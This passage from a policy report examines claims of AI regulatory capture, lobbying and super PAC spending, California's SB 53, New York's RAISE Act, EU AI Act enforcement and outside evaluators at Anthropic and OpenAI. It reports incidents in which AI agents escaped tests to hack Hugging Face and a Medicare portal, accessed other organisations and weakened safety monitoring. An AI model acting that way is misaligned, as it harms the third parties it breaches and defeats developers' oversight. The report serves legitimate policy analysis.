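This is evidence against one kind of capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else can match. However, a citation count does not measure how useful a comment is. A developer might cite no sources and still report unpublished test results that an agency cannot get elsewhere. The study also leaves out private meetings. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found businesses influence agencies' final rules more than other commenters do, and they conclude only that the industry probably does not capture regulators through comments alone.

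*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claims and calls the problem an emergency. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to influence public debate, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing law. The list is a useful guide to where to look for capture, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure its extent. Some of their instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test, since a company can break copyright law without having captured the copyright regulator.

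### Federal lobbying

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. According to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the watchdog group POGO, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, around half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

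Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than AI labs do. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. According to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026, much as in earlier years. Over the same period, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations.

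Brendan Steinhauser, an AI safety advocate, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, because Anthropic has asked Congress for binding rules. Anthropic also had a separate reason to hire lobbyists, because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon for most of 2026. The lobbying totals include work on data centres, chip exports and government contracts, so they show that AI companies want more from Washington than before, but not what they want or whether they got it.

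### The campaign groups and the November elections

Companies and their executives can also pay for election campaigns through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

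The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets significant backing from Anthropic.

Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's frontier-model law and sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The contest accounted for about two-fifths of the networks' primary spending, according to an analysis of filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

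The industry's side did poorly in the November elections. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future put most of its other general-election money into safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in competitive races, most of the combined money from crypto and AI groups went to losing candidates.

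Stan quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, but most Republicans backed by either network lost. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost whatever the AI groups did. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger about data centres also helped Democrats. The results are therefore weak evidence of what voters think of safety testing.

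Election spending can influence lawmakers even when it fails to elect anyone. A legislator who watched the campaign against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry groups' aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. This is unusually open evidence of intent and action, the third part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. But Congress has not yet passed the national rulebook that Leading the Future wants, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, a vote that an industry that had captured Congress would probably have won.

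### Officials with a financial stake

Federal law generally makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances. The government can waive this rule if it decides that an official's interest is too small to affect the integrity of their work.

Sacks, a venture capitalist, received waivers in 2025 for his work on cryptocurrency and AI. They let him advise on national AI policy while keeping investments that the policy might make more valuable. The White House's own lawyer approved the waivers, so nobody independent of Trump made the decision. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest, saying he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

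Elon Musk's case differs because he was a major donor as well as an official. Birhane and colleagues report that he contributed $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. He then led the administration's cost-cutting effort in early 2025 while running xAI, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Interests like these are good reasons for stricter disclosure and for keeping some officials out of some decisions, but they show only a motive and an opportunity for capture. Sacks has publicly argued for light regulation and might hold the same view if he owned no shares. Better evidence would be a decision that helped his investments but contradicted his stated principles, or messages showing that a company he had invested in asked for the decision.

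### The charge that safety advocacy is itself capture

In October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups. On this view, a rich company exaggerates the dangers of AI so that governments will adopt rules its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even rules with real health or safety benefits can reduce competition. Large drug companies can pay for the trials the Food and Drug Administration requires more easily than small ones can. The banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis made banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business. An AI law that required outside audits and round-the-clock security staff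 could similarly protect the public while also protecting the largest developers from smaller competitors.

Those effects would not prove that Anthropic intended them, and Sacks's charge should have to meet the same standard as the charge against the industry. Several kinds of evidence would support it:

- internal documents in which Anthropic predicts that a rule will hurt its rivals more than itself
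- lobbying against exemptions for small companies, or for thresholds just low enough to catch its closest competitors
- support for rules that match what it already does, and opposition to equally useful ones that would cost it more
- demands for regulation that get stronger when a rival catches up

Some public evidence weighs against the charge of regulatory capture. Dario Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported California's frontier-model law, whose main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so start-ups below that level escape most of the cost. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised the possibility that companies would use AI rules against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*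 is sceptical of a central regulator, but it also notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades.

The California exemption does not rule out regulatory capture. A rival above the threshold still has to comply, and a company that already publishes safety plans gives up little by supporting a law that requires them. One of Wei's interviewees suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law for this reason. That motive is self-interested, but the law might still be good policy if the practices are sound.

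*It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) makes a broader accusation, that the big companies need not capture AI rules because they created them. The White House accord of September 2026 partly fits this account. Its signatories were six of the largest AI companies, and Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But a voluntary accord cannot shut anyone out. The secret review framework is a better example, because large developers saw it while makers of open-source models mostly did not. That advantage came from how officials shared the framework, and no public evidence shows that the large developers asked for it.

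Many of the accusers have interests of their own. Sacks and Andreessen invest in start-ups that would prefer fewer rules, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some capture claims that serve the companies making them. Neither Sacks's investments nor Anthropic's size is proof of wrongdoing. Any strategy Anthropic may have for capturing the federal government had little success in 2026, when the Pentagon excluded its products and the Commerce Department took its newest model off the market.

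### Comparing four explanations

Capture is one of several possible reasons the federal government has done so little to regulate the safety of frontier models. Officials may believe in light regulation, their agencies may lack the means to do more, or they may fear that rules would let China overtake the United States.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Events that fit | Events that fit badly |
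|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Policy moves towards what leading developers ask for, and officials rarely hurt them | The accord's reliance on self-policing; a shorter period for pre-release review | The exclusion of Anthropic; the Fable order; the delay to GPT-5.6 |
| Deliberate policy | Officials announce light regulation in advance and keep to it even when companies want more | The repeal of Biden's order; no federal licensing law despite Anthropic's request for one | Sudden interventions against particular companies |
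| Lack of capacity | Agencies act where they have staff, money and legal power | CAISI's $10 million budget; staff cuts at the FTC | The Commerce Department's quick action on Fable; the end of CAISI's public safety reports |
| Fear of losing to China | Few burdens on American developers, and strict limits on what China can get | Trump's reason for cancelling the May signing; the stated reason for the Fable order | The sale of advanced chips to China; the exclusion of a leading American supplier |

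The orders against Anthropic are the clearest problem for the capture theory. Capture could still explain them if Anthropic's competitors were behind them, and OpenAI did quickly announce its own Pentagon deal. But officials held back OpenAI's model too. Nobody has published evidence that a competitor asked for the exclusion or the export controls, and without such evidence this explanation fails the third part of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

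Capture is more plausible for some smaller decisions. Technology companies resisted Kevin Hassett's idea of FDA-style approval for AI models, and the review period in Trump's order then shrank from 90 days in an early draft to 30. Policy moved in the industry's direction after companies objected, which is roughly the pattern Carpenter and Moss describe. However, Hassett's own colleagues also objected, and Trump cited competition with China. Records of who spoke to the White House between the two drafts would show how much the companies mattered.

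The China explanation is difficult to separate from capture because companies promote it. Wei's interviewees said that companies regularly told policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States could win an "AI arms race", and Birhane and colleagues found that the national interest was one of the most common arguments in the articles they studied. Officials may therefore sincerely fear China and still have got the idea from the industry that safety rules would help China. But they also hear about China from the intelligence agencies, so their concern may not come only from companies that sell AI models.

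The best test of whether the government is trying to beat China or please a company is a decision where those aims conflict. Nvidia wanted to sell advanced chips to China, while Anthropic wanted the government to stop such sales. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers and give the government 25 per cent of the proceeds. Supporters argued that China would otherwise build its own chip industry faster, but a government guided mainly by fear of China would probably not have risked the sales. The decision fits successful lobbying by Nvidia better than most of the safety decisions do. It also shows why it is hard to treat "the industry" as a single interest, since Nvidia got what it wanted and Anthropic did not.

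Lack of capacity is only a partial explanation for inaction. Congress and the administration have kept CAISI small. A small budget also doesn't explain why CAISI stopped publishing safety reports while it was still testing models, since releasing a finished report costs little compared with running the tests.

Deliberate policy explains the absence of general rules better than the other three explanations do, since repealing Biden's order was an election promise. It explains the interventions of 2026 only if the administration also dislikes rules that bind the government. A president who values his own discretion might refuse to create a regulator and still order a particular company to withdraw a model. Because this account is flexible enough to fit both the inaction and the orders, its supporters should say in advance what evidence would count against it.

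The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is a chance to test these explanations. If the FTC closes the case because it cannot afford to continue, or because a court rejects its legal theory, limits on its capacity and legal power will look more important. If it stops after Trump or its chairman says that a case would hurt the country's position against China, deliberate policy or fear of China would be the natural explanation. Capture would become much more persuasive if the staff recommended a complaint, the companies lobbied against it, and the commissioners dropped it without a reason supported by the evidence. Outsiders could tell these outcomes apart only if the FTC published its reasons or Congress obtained the staff's recommendation.

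## State and foreign regulators as a substitute

Despite the federal government's inaction, frontier developers have to obey some state and foreign safety laws. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers under the EU's law since August 2026. All three laws mainly require companies to write down and disclose how they handle risk, and only the Commission can order a model off the market.

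### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold Biden used for his reporting requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

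A large developer must publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Each new model also needs a public report. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and their results, and describe any part outsiders played.

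Under SB 53, a company that departs from its own safety plan breaks California law, but the state does not judge whether the plan is good enough. That gives companies a reason to write vague plans. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and called its own wording ambiguous. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and the office does not appear to have sued over this or anything else under the law.

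California's law covers models that the public cannot use yet. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Trump's voluntary review does not cover this internal use.

California's incident-reporting rule is weaker than it sounds. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. But a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, hurt nobody, so on the most natural reading of the law OpenAI did not have to tell California. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count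 without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring come closer to meeting this definition.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and a large developer must give them a way to report anonymously within the company. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

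Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. The public sees little of what the state receives, because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of these reports every year.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

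Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It dropped the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators replaced much of the text with that of California's SB 53. The original bill's coverage test combined computing power with a training cost above $100 million, but the final law uses SB 53's test. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and follow them.

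New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, far sooner than in California. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own, but it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so New York can fill gaps without passing another law. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* adds that developers will have to file disclosures with the state. Nobody knows yet how strictly New York will enforce the Act, since it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

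### The federal attempt to displace state law

Congress came close to stopping such laws before either governor signed one. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate tied a version of the ban to broadband funding, then removed it on 1 July, with only one senator voting to keep it. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add pre-emption, which lets federal law override state law, to the annual defence bill.

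Trump then tried to curb state AI laws himself through Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to list the state laws he considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose leftover money from a $42 billion broadband programme, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard.

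An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, the Constitution itself, federal statutes and treaties take priority over state law, but a presidential order does not. A federal agency's rule can override state law, but only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. The Federal Communications Commission regulates communication by wire and radio, so to override a state AI law, it would have to explain how that power covers an AI developer's safety plan.

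The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. One of its arguments is that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. The free-speech argument is more promising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social-media companies to report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to express opinions about catastrophic risk. California would answer that SB 53 requires a company to report what it does to prevent accidents, as a state might require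 of a chemical plant.

In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over the state's law on discrimination by automated systems. That law dealt with decisions such as hiring and lending, so the case is a poor guide to how SB 53 would fare. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned in January that the RAISE Act could also face a federal challenge, but the department does not appear to have sued over either frontier-model law.

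The funding threat may be more effective than the lawsuits. Congress can attach conditions to grants, and in 2018 a court stopped Trump from adding his own when he tried to withhold money from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. But a rural state that needs broadband money might quietly drop an AI bill rather than spend years in court challenging the conditions.

### One national rule, or none

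The argument for a single national rule is that a company trains one model and sells it in every state, so the strictest large state in effect sets the standard for people who cannot vote in its elections. States also lack access to the classified evidence that might show which models are dangerous. From January 2027, a developer could have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York within three, and legislators in other states introduce hundreds of AI bills a year. A start-up that grows past the thresholds would have to employ lawyers to track them all.

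New York copied much of California's law, so complying with both is less of a burden than opponents predicted, at least for frontier safety. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can probably manage two similar safety plans. It is reasonable to worry that companies will eventually face 50 different laws, but they do not yet.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, on the ground that it is an inherently interstate activity, and from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. It also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of the same month combined pre-emption of state law with new federal duties on developers. Neither became law, and Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. The three main frontier-safety proposals before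 Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

Under the White House's version, developers would no longer have to follow a published safety plan or report what they learn about internal use, and safety staff would lose their specific protection. No federal rules would replace these requirements and protections. Wanting uniform rules is a reason to have a federal standard, but not a reason to have no standard, unless one also thinks that voluntary commitments are enough. California anticipated a federal standard by allowing its officials to accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules. State laws could also help Congress write a better statute later. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for future regulation without halting AI development, although an anonymised annual summary may not give Congress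 much useful information.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and has no revenue test. According to the European Commission's guidance, the rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office handles most of the enforcement and says it will still try informal talks first.

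If talks fail, the European Commission can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access it may require, which can include the weights, the source code and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make a company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. CAISI, the American testing unit, can't demand any of this.

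The Commission can then require changes, restrict sales of the model, or have the developer withdraw or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). A developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if it sees a risk of serious damage and has preliminary grounds to think the developer broke the Act.

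The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for ignoring a request for information, or answering it misleadingly, as for breaking a safety rule. Actual fines may be much lower because the Commission must consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted.

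Before fining a company, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond. The company can see the documents cited in those findings, except for confidential passages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic got much less procedural protection in June, when the Commerce Department gave no facts in the letter that took Fable 5 off the market.

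| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations, and $500 million revenue for most duties | The same | 10^25 operations for systemic risk |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows five days for a serious cyber breach |
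| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop sales | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

Regulators need staff to use these powers. At the European Commission's AI Office, 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Pour Demain and others say that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. A developer might be able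 to avoid extra scrutiny by understating how much computing power it used.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the research exemption

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

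The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about summer incidents in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. According to a later report summarised by Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

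Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening a case would not mean that either company had broken the law.

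The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover what happened. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents, because the models escaped during tests. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a developer must find out what a model can do before it knows which safeguards to add.

The Commission can cite another part of the Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from the "development" of a model as well as its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would have very little effect. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The Commission's case would be stronger if either company had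 been testing a model it already sold in Europe.

The Act's exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent loose on the internet is certainly operating in those conditions. But the drafters had planned field trials in mind, and a company would reply that it meant to keep the agent in a sealed environment. The EU's judges may have to decide. If they side with the companies, the Commission could regulate a model when it goes on sale but not during the months of testing in which these incidents happened.

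### American pressure on Brussels

The Trump administration has opposed European regulation of American technology companies since early 2025. That April the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act for developers. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the United States. The administration argues that Europe builds few leading technology companies of its own, and uses fines on foreign ones to raise money and set policy.

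Most of these threats concerned online content, competition and digital taxes. It is hard to tell how much they have affected AI. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027. The official reason was that technical standards were not ready, and European companies had also lobbied for the delay. Lawfare notes that the delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Those powers took effect on schedule, and the Commission used them within weeks, which is some evidence that it has not given in to the threats.

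A large fine would be a harder test for the Commission than a questionnaire. The Commission might accept weak commitments from OpenAI or Anthropic because it feared tariffs on European cars, and it would have little reason to admit this. Outsiders could judge whether the commitments would have prevented the incidents. After Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November, EU leaders renewed their push for global AI rules, hoping he would be less able to resist, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk.

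Export controls give Washington a more direct way to interfere. The Commission can require access to a model's weights, but American export law plausibly covers sending them abroad. If the Commerce Department sent a developer another letter like the one in June, the company might have to either break American law or refuse the Commission and risk a fine. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, but the offer would be of little use if Washington objected.

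### The Australian Medicare portal

Australia has neither California's developers nor the EU's large market. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government learned of it only in September. By November the government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to Information Age.

In December 2025, before the breach, Australia had dropped plans for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI, preferring to apply existing laws. It also announced an AI Safety Institute with about A$30 million to test models and advise regulators. Existing laws fit the Medicare case badly. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation that holds personal data to report a serious breach, but the organisation can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and the intruder has no duty to report it. Hacking offences generally require intent, which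 would also be an obstacle for American prosecutors.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's law did not require OpenAI to tell the Australian government, which was best placed to check what the agent had seen and fix the vulnerability. Because nobody was injured, SB 53 did not clearly require a report at all, and any report would have gone confidentially to an office in California. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. The EU's law requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities within the EU.

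Australia could pass a law requiring any developer that sells there to report a break-in within days, and it could fine OpenAI's local business for failing to do so. Such a law would have shortened the three-month delay. Preventing the next breach is harder, because the tests take place in another country and Australian inspectors have no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco.

### Protection beyond the border

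Foreigners benefit most when a regulator changes how a company develops its models. If the Commission made OpenAI cut its test environments off from the internet, an Australian patient would be about as safe from an escaped agent as a German one, because OpenAI would have little reason to seal off some experiments and not others. A hospital in Brazil can also read the safety plans published in California, and a company that secures its weights to comply with SB 53 protects people abroad too.

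Restrictions on sales protect far fewer people. A model the Commission removed from the European market could remain available in Texas or Brazil, and an agent running on American computers could still break into a European hospital. Companies sometimes keep products out of Europe to avoid its rules, as Meta did with some of its AI models in 2024. The possibility that a developer will leave also limits how strict the Commission can be, though few companies would lightly give up a market of about 450 million people.

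California is better placed to influence development because several leading developers work there and could not easily move their staff. But its law only lets officials collect information and seek modest fines, not stop an experiment or a release. The legislature could add that power if Congress does not prevent it. For now, people elsewhere in the United States depend on California and the EU to enforce their rules, though they cannot vote in either place.

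Governments could help protect each other's public by sharing what developers report to them. In June, Australia would have benefited more from a short agreement requiring the EU or California to warn another country when a report concerned that country's computers than from a larger EU fine. Such an agreement would need exceptions to the confidentiality rules, and it would work only if the developer reported the incident to the EU or California.

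## Independent evaluators and auditors

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began inviting a few people from third-party evaluators to examine their work. These evaluators are organisations outside both company and government that test models or audit safety practices. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to use such organisations, which may become the public's main source of independent information about unreleased models.

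### What an evaluator needs

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models before launch since GPT-4 in 2023. But until recently, outsiders across the industry often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on how well a company monitors its models, which nobody can judge from the model alone. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. An evaluator therefore needs to see training records, monitoring systems and unreleased models, and to talk to the people who work on them.

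An evaluator also needs expert staff and income that does not depend on pleasing the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as requirements, and says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

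An evaluator that finds a problem must be free to publish it, and somebody must have a duty to act on it. An AI evaluator can usually only write a report, unlike a fire inspector, who can close a building after finding a locked exit.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator. They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can make them redact certain sensitive information. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

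On 5 November METR published its first big study under high access, on whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to find faults in each model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

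METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimate of 1.9 fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to more complicated work.

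Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions, Pip White (2026), head of the company's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the committee could not have the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

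Anthropic's reason is partly safety, since a method for faster AI research could speed up every developer, but any company would also want to keep such a method from its competitors. Britain's AI Security Institute already handles sensitive information about Anthropic's models, and could tell MPs, after examining the evidence, whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

METR has been willing to criticise its host publicly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because the case relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of evidence that had appeared since. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November,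 METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Because METR agreed in both reviews that the risk was low, they do not show how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that thought the risk was too high.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

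| Assessor | What it examines | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | It sets its own priorities within that run |
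| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
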